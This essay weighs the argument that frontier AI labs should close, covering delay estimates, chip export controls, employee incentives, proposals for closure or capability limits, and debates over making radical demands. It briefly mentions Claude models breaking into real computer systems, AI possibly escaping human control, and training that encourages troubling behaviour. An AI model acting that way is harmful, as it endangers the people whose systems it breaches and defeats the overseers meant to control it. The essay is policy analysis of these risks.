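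Estimates from 2026 show that the effect of stopping depends heavily on who stops. In an article for the AI Futures Project, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's November delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. At the illustrative rate of 2 points a year, a three-day delay would reduce risk by less than 0.02 points. The estimate doesn't show what closing three labs would achieve, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors didn't stop at all. But it does suggest that the length of one company's delay is a poor measure of how long dangerous capabilities are postponed.

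Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the same group's plan for a much longer delay, which would put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing the labs to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. A 14-year delay would be worth 28 points at the rate used above. But the plan depends on restraining many developers together, whereas Leake would start by shutting down three.

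### The predictions after three years

The commenter's claim that nobody else had woken up was doubtful even then. Fortune (2023) had already reported in July that Elon Musk, who had just founded xAI, was racing Sam Altman to create superintelligence. Musk partly fits the believer theory because he helped found OpenAI over similar fears, and the commenter joked that Musk and Altman were the only people who mattered. The commenter was right about Inflection, which stopped competing at the frontier in 2024 after Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

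Mistral is a better counterexample. Hogg (2025) reports in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans* that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, built a French challenger to ChatGPT while regarding other executives' obsession with superintelligence as "very religious". Mistral shows that people will found and fund a company to build large language models without sharing the labs' vision. It has not overtaken the three labs, so it does not prove that a sceptic would have built AGI just as fast. The commenter had thought building language models mostly safe, but the Claude models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 are also language models, trained to act as agents.

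Revenue growth has changed the argument most. The believer theory depended on AGI research being a poor business, and the commenter conceded that it would become more profitable as AGI approached. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, but O O's remark about Uber applies, because investors will fund years of losses if they expect a large enough market. If Anthropic closed now, its customers would have billions of dollars a month to spend elsewhere.

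Some of the labs' users could switch to existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without waiting for a new company. The best of these models are Chinese and are only some months behind the leading American ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies that use Chinese models. Downloaded copies of a model would also remain usable if the lab that made it closed.

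Followers lag the American labs by some months, but closing those labs could delay PAI by longer, because followers can learn from the leaders and would then have to find the next steps themselves. Even so, a delay of decades is now very hard to believe without some other restriction. It was more plausible in 2023, when fewer companies were competing with much less money, so Leake's proposal would probably have gained more time then.

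Competition with China has also become part of the labs' politics. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes AI executives bringing rival plans for superintelligence to Washington and disagreeing about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. The outcome will affect how the United States competes with China and whether its government can slow the race in an emergency. Leake dismissed China as a concern, but the question remains open for the people who would have to act on it.

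### Chips as a point of control

The opponent who rejected the lone-innovator theory thought that anyone who wanted to halt AI should target the hardware supply, because new believers would appear and use the chips as long as factories kept shipping them. The commenter who had started the exchange agreed that restricting chips would be more robust than closing the labs. The opponent warned that the opportunity would not last, and compared a world full of AI chips to one in which every corner shop sold plutonium.

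Others have since built policy proposals on this idea. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that chips are a key place to intervene, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said AI companies keep going partly because they think somebody else will build the technology if they don't. He also said the race could not continue at anything like its current pace if nobody in the world could get huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them.

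There is now some evidence that chips limit even a determined competitor. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

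Chinese labs have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

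If that forecast is right, chip rules can slow a successor that doesn't intend to slow down. This makes the China argument weaker than it was in 2023, since the United States could close its own labs and still restrict its main rival. But the current rules are meant to keep American companies ahead. They leave xAI and every other American developer free to buy the chips that a closed lab would no longer need.

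Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could go on using current AI systems that are safe. Because the two governments do not trust each other, much of the proposal concerns how each could verify the other's compliance. The agreement would also bind any company that tried to take a closed lab's place, but unlike Leake's demand, it needs the consent of two governments.

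## Is closure a realistic demand, and does making it help?

Leake's demand depends on persuading the people who run the labs or work in them. Leake tells employees to quit or slow their employer down, and the fourth premise of the argument is that they gain nothing by carrying on as before.

### Self-interest and altruism

Suppose a year of an engineer's work at a lab adds a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. If the engineer values their own life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use to weigh the cost of safety rules, the risk to their own life costs them $10 that year. If the lab pays $300,000 a year more than their next-best job, a purely selfish engineer would stay, even if they valued their life at $1 billion and the risk cost them $1,000. But about 8 billion people are alive, so the same chance amounts to an expected loss of 8,000 lives.

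People with more influence face different sums. These figures are again only illustrative:

| Who stops | Fall in the chance that everyone dies | Selfish gain at $10 million a life | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | One in a million | $10 | 8,000 |
| Leading researcher | One in 10,000 | $1,000 | 800,000 |
| Chief executive who closes a lab | One in 100 | $100,000 | 80 million |

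The engineer would have to lower the risk by 3 percentage points to justify giving up $300,000 on selfish grounds, which hardly anyone can do alone. Leake could reply that money loses its value once PAI arrives, so the engineer gives up only what the extra pay would buy before then. This helps, but not enough, because if quitting lowers the risk by one in a million, it is in the engineer's interest only if they value survival more than a million times as much as whatever the money would buy.

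The argument from self-interest works better on chief executives, who have more influence over the risk and less need for the money. One LessWrong commenter thought that top executives would not notice the lost millions, and that the hard part would be telling close colleagues to abandon their work.

In later comments, Leake extends the argument to investors, writing that even an entirely selfish person would do better to donate to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, than to buy shares in Nvidia. For a selfish donor who values their own life at $10 million, a $10,000 donation would have to lower their risk of death by at least one in a thousand to be worth it. An altruist, who also counts other people's lives, could justify the same donation with a far smaller reduction in risk.

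A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found the essay condescending, because Leake claimed to know what was best for other people and told them to leave prestigious jobs. The commenter suggested that telling them to quit smoking would have been different. The complaint is fair, because smoking noticeably shortens the smoker's own life, while one engineer's work barely changes that engineer's chance of survival.

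Leake has also compared the labs' leaders with the heads of big organisations in fiction, who are usually evil, sometimes good and very rarely suicidal fools. Leake thinks the public cannot take extinction seriously while it assumes that the labs act in their own interest. But the people at the labs need not be fools. They may face a collective action problem, in which each employee sensibly serves their own interests but together they put themselves in danger.

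Another LessWrong commenter proposed a contract to solve it. Engineers at certain labs would agree to quit together if at least 90% of them signed by the end of 2024. If too few signed, each signer would get $500. Economists call this a dominant assurance contract. In the standard example, it works because everybody's signature is necessary, so nobody can hold out and still enjoy the result. With a 90% threshold, an engineer who expected the contract to succeed could refuse to sign, keep the job and benefit from everyone else's departure.

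The same discussion included a more basic reason why the engineers might not sign. Those at DeepMind may think their company is more responsible than Meta, those at OpenAI that theirs is more responsible than DeepMind, and those at Anthropic that theirs is more responsible than all the others. Each group would then consider it irresponsible to leave. Someone who did capabilities work at Anthropic took a similar view in a 2025 LessWrong debate. They called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and favoured a global moratorium lasting decades, but thought their own work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence. They would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other labs had felt the same way.

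An altruist who believes that staying lowers the risk has no reason to follow Leake's advice, however many lives are at stake. Samin thinks dozens of Anthropic's capabilities staff mistakenly hold this belief and would refuse similar work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, sets a stricter limit on taking part. He guesses in *Principles for the AGI Race* that even a one-in-1,000 chance of doom is probably too high, and he expects AI companies to take many such gambles as their systems improve. Ten independent gambles at those odds would carry a combined risk of about 1%.

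### Quitting or slowing down from within

Leake suggests that employees who stay should be totally unproductive at technical work and argue for safety checks that slow progress. Employees can argue for checks honestly, but secretly doing nothing means taking a salary under false pretences, and it could also damage safety work. If managers suspect that worried employees are deliberately wasting time, they have a reason to distrust every delay those employees request, including the ones that would catch a dangerous model.

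A later LessWrong post, *OpenAI employees, now is the time to stop doing good work*, raised the idea again. A commenter there defended slacking off and playing office politics as forms of protest, if they did more good than quitting. The commenter argued that OpenAI's stated mission to benefit all of humanity doesn't oblige anyone to defer to Sam Altman about how to do that. The commenter also asked whether it would be dishonourable for an excellent engineer to accept a promotion to a management job they would do less well. But the company knows about the promotion and can reverse it, whereas slacking works only as long as nobody finds out.

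Employees can also protest openly. In an Effective Altruism Forum reply to *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a user called huw recommended forming a union, which takes relatively few resources and is easy when talent is scarce. In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs asked in an open letter for the ability to slow AI development if necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that well-known researchers were especially likely to sign, and distinguishes preparing to slow down from actually doing it. The signatories ask for much less than Leake does, but they don't have to deceive their employers.

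The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio then urged others to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). Bengio's appeal is close to Leake's, but he addresses it to people who already put safety first.

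Resignations do not always slow AI down, because former employees can start new labs, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. For an altruist, what an employee does next can therefore matter as much as the decision to leave.

### Could a lab actually close?

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and appointed an interim chief executive to run the company. Most of the staff then threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned. One LessWrong commenter got both the date and the event wrong, writing that the board had tried to shut the company down around 2024, probably in reaction to early reasoning models, and had failed completely.

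The crisis is still relevant because a board that really tried to close a lab could face the same revolt. Employees would lose their jobs and shares as well as their chief executive, and a rival could hire them as a group. For huw, the crisis showed that staff have real power, which they could also use to make a company stop.

The commenter was replying to the LessWrong copy of Michael Dickens's *A frontier AI company should shut down*, which Dickens posted on 15 June 2026. He lists Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) and a 2025 short post by niplav as earlier discussions. Leake wants every lab to close, but Dickens asks for only one and does not care which. He wants it to announce that it is closing because it does not know how to make powerful AI safe and does not want to be responsible for killing everyone.

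Dickens answers two practical objections. The first is that a company that shut down could no longer do safety research. Dickens thinks the labs' research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, partly because they treat alignment as an engineering problem when important parts of it are not. Alternatively, a lab could spend its entire budget on safety research and international coordination until the money ran out. It wouldn't need to build new frontier models, since it could study existing ones and negotiate access to its rivals' latest models.

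The second objection is that investors might sue. Dickens believes Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Dickens is less sure about OpenAI, a for-profit company partly owned by a non-profit, but thinks fear of a lawsuit is a terrible reason to risk killing everyone.

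This is a good moral reply, but it is legally incomplete. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a board can stop a project alone but normally needs a shareholder vote to dissolve the company. One commenter doubted that people who had just invested in the company would vote to dissolve it, and asked what would stop employees, another company or the government from taking over. A second commenter proposed that any AI company about to go public should first write the option of closing into its rules, and cited news reports that Elon Musk had arranged SpaceX's governance so that shareholders could not sue him.

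The government might also order a lab to switch off its models. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced in 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. Companies would then have some of the technical means needed for a shutdown, though the bill would not stop them from training new models.

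Nobody in the discussion found a company that had closed for comparable reasons. When someone asked whether any tobacco company had shut down once the dangers of smoking were common knowledge, the closest example anyone offered was the clothing company Patagonia. In 2022 its owners gave 98% of its shares, all non-voting, to a non-profit that funds climate work, but the company stayed in business. Another commenter asked why an AI lab would close over a disputed risk when countries had kept their nuclear weapons programmes despite an obvious risk. South Africa did voluntarily dismantle its small nuclear arsenal around 1990, but no investors stood to lose money.

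### The signal that closure would send

Dickens recommends closure mainly for its effect on governments and rival companies. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announced that its product might kill everyone and gave up the business, governments would have to consider that it was sincere. Rivals that claim they would slow down if others did would also see that one company had already stopped. Dickens thinks closure would probably not bring about good regulation by itself, but has a better chance of doing so than racing ahead while doing some safety research.

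This is a reason to accept Leake's fifth premise, that closing labs would lower the total risk, even if successors catch up quickly. A short delay could be worthwhile if the closure persuaded governments to restrain everyone. But people would have to interpret the closure as Dickens hopes, and many commenters doubted that they would.

David T, on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected most people to see a closure as a loss-making company inventing excuses as the AI bubble burst. He thought only OpenAI or Anthropic was prominent enough to persuade ordinary people and policymakers, and both were preparing to sell shares instead. Emmanuel Chaves replied that people would notice the companies' enormous valuations as well as their losses. On LessWrong, some feared that Anthropic's conflict with the White House would make closure look like surrender, and others thought closure would help only if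 the public had already seen frightening evidence of the danger.

A competitor could also use the announcement as an advertisement. One commenter imagined its chief executive telling investors the next day that AI had become so powerful that a rival had shut down in fear, but that their own company had a new technique to make it safe. Leake believes more generally that news of AI's power does more harm by inspiring people to build it than good by frightening them, since it takes only one sufficiently capable builder to kill everyone. A closure would spread that news widely. This was a more serious concern in 2023 than it is now, when governments and investors mostly know that AI is powerful.

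JoshYou predicted an extremely intense backlash from technology executives, AI researchers and pro-business politicians. He said that Altman's dismissal had made the technology industry think less of AI safety for about a year, and that closing a lab would be a much bigger event. But the OpenAI board gave the public little explanation for the dismissal, while Dickens's plan depends on a clear one. The dismissal is therefore better evidence that a closure would anger investors and staff than that nobody would believe the warning.

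### Stopping without closing

Several commenters asked why the company had to close when it could instead stop training more capable models, keep selling its existing ones, and use the income for safety research. Aleksei Khvostov thought that a public freeze like this might avoid both losing safety staff and appearing to have failed financially. Ozzie Gooen estimated that full closure might destroy a trillion dollars of value, while the really dangerous work might be only part of what the company did.

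LessWrong users suggested versions of a halt for Anthropic in particular. It could stop at Mythos 5, or stop pretraining new models and only refine those it had. Under the second option, models could still become much more capable through refinement. The commenter who proposed this option worried about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes and seems to encourage troubling behaviour more than pretraining does.

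These proposals are close to Leake's weaker demand, that a lab stop capabilities work and do only alignment. They are also easier to carry out, since a board could order a freeze without dissolving the company, and the labs' temporary pauses in 2026 have shown that training can stop while the business continues. But as rivals released better models, customers would leave, and the company would have less money for research and a growing temptation to resume capabilities work.

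Agreed limits are meant to remove that temptation by binding rivals too. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggest setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

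Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to using perplexity as the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that worried the LessWrong commenter.

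Dickens had asked people who thought a lab should close under some conditions, but not yet, how anyone would know when the time had come. OpenAI's proposal raises a similar question, and the labs don't yet agree on what to measure. Unlike Leake's demand, the proposal would let development continue whenever a lab could show that its safeguards were good enough. Leake thinks no lab knows how to make PAI safe, and on that view the value of the proposal's limits depends on whether anyone would enforce them against a lab that wanted to proceed.

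### Asking for something unlikely

Dickens saw a minimal chance that any company would shut down under current circumstances, but thought it worth saying publicly that one should. Yudkowsky had defended making such demands in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, arguing that people who first hear about the danger and want to stop deserve an honest account of what stopping would take, and that policymakers will accept so large a demand only if they realise that their own children are at risk.

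In a 2023 post, Leahy and Gabe argued that honesty is a duty. They had met many people in AI safety who privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly promoted milder policies, such as companies' promises to hold back if tests revealed danger. They called this lying for personal gain. In their experience, it let politicians and AI companies dismiss anyone who asked for a stop as an extremist.

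Commenters objected that supporting a second-best policy is not a lie. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if a legislature won't pass more, as long as they don't hide that they prefer $20. Another commenter said that many people at the labs might not believe that progress should stop, and that the proposed rule would treat real disagreement as dishonesty. A defender thought a radical demand might make moderate ones look more reasonable, which social movement researchers call the radical flank effect.

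The 2025 LessWrong debate was about lab employees. The post that started it asked those who would prefer a ban on AGI to say so publicly, even if they stayed in their jobs. Many people might want to stop, but each will keep racing unless they know the others want to stop too. Public statements can create this common knowledge and give politicians who ask whether experts really support a halt something to cite.

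A Google DeepMind researcher replied that a ban was not politically realistic and that safety staff could lose their influence over senior managers by making public statements. The researcher doubted that more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees would speak out, and preferred to make the case inside the company. Someone who disagreed thought that even a dozen respected people speaking out at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. A former OpenAI employee remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, even when they hardly cared whether they kept the job.

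A participant who had signed the 2023 pause letter came to think it was premature, and feared that early demands would use up political support that a later pause might need. Defenders answered that people can say a coordinated stop would be better than a race without demanding an immediate stop.

The evidence on how audiences respond is mostly anecdotal. According to openparliament.ca, Krueger complained to the Canadian committee that people dismiss extinction warnings as a corporate publicity stunt, although researchers had such concerns long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies' finances make the suspicion understandable. When two Anthropic employees warned in June 2026 that self-improving AI might escape human control, 512 Pixels ran the headline *Anthropic Calls for Pausing Frontier AI Development as It Files for IPO* (2026).

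This suspicion was harder to apply to Coxon, who had given up his job. His warning spread far beyond people who follow technology, but a reporter for Fortune (2026) thought it more likely to cause anxiety than change. She wrote that he was vague, offered no proof, and did not identify any project that someone could shut down to avoid the danger.

Leake does better on the last point by naming the companies and telling them exactly what to do. But the essay offers little more proof, and its appeal to honesty does not justify Leake's certainty. The joint statement that Leahy and Gabe wanted safety organisations to publish put the chance of everyone dying at more than 10% if progress continued. Leake could have made the same demand with a figure like that, and the safety researcher who downvoted the essay for its overconfidence would have had much less to criticise.
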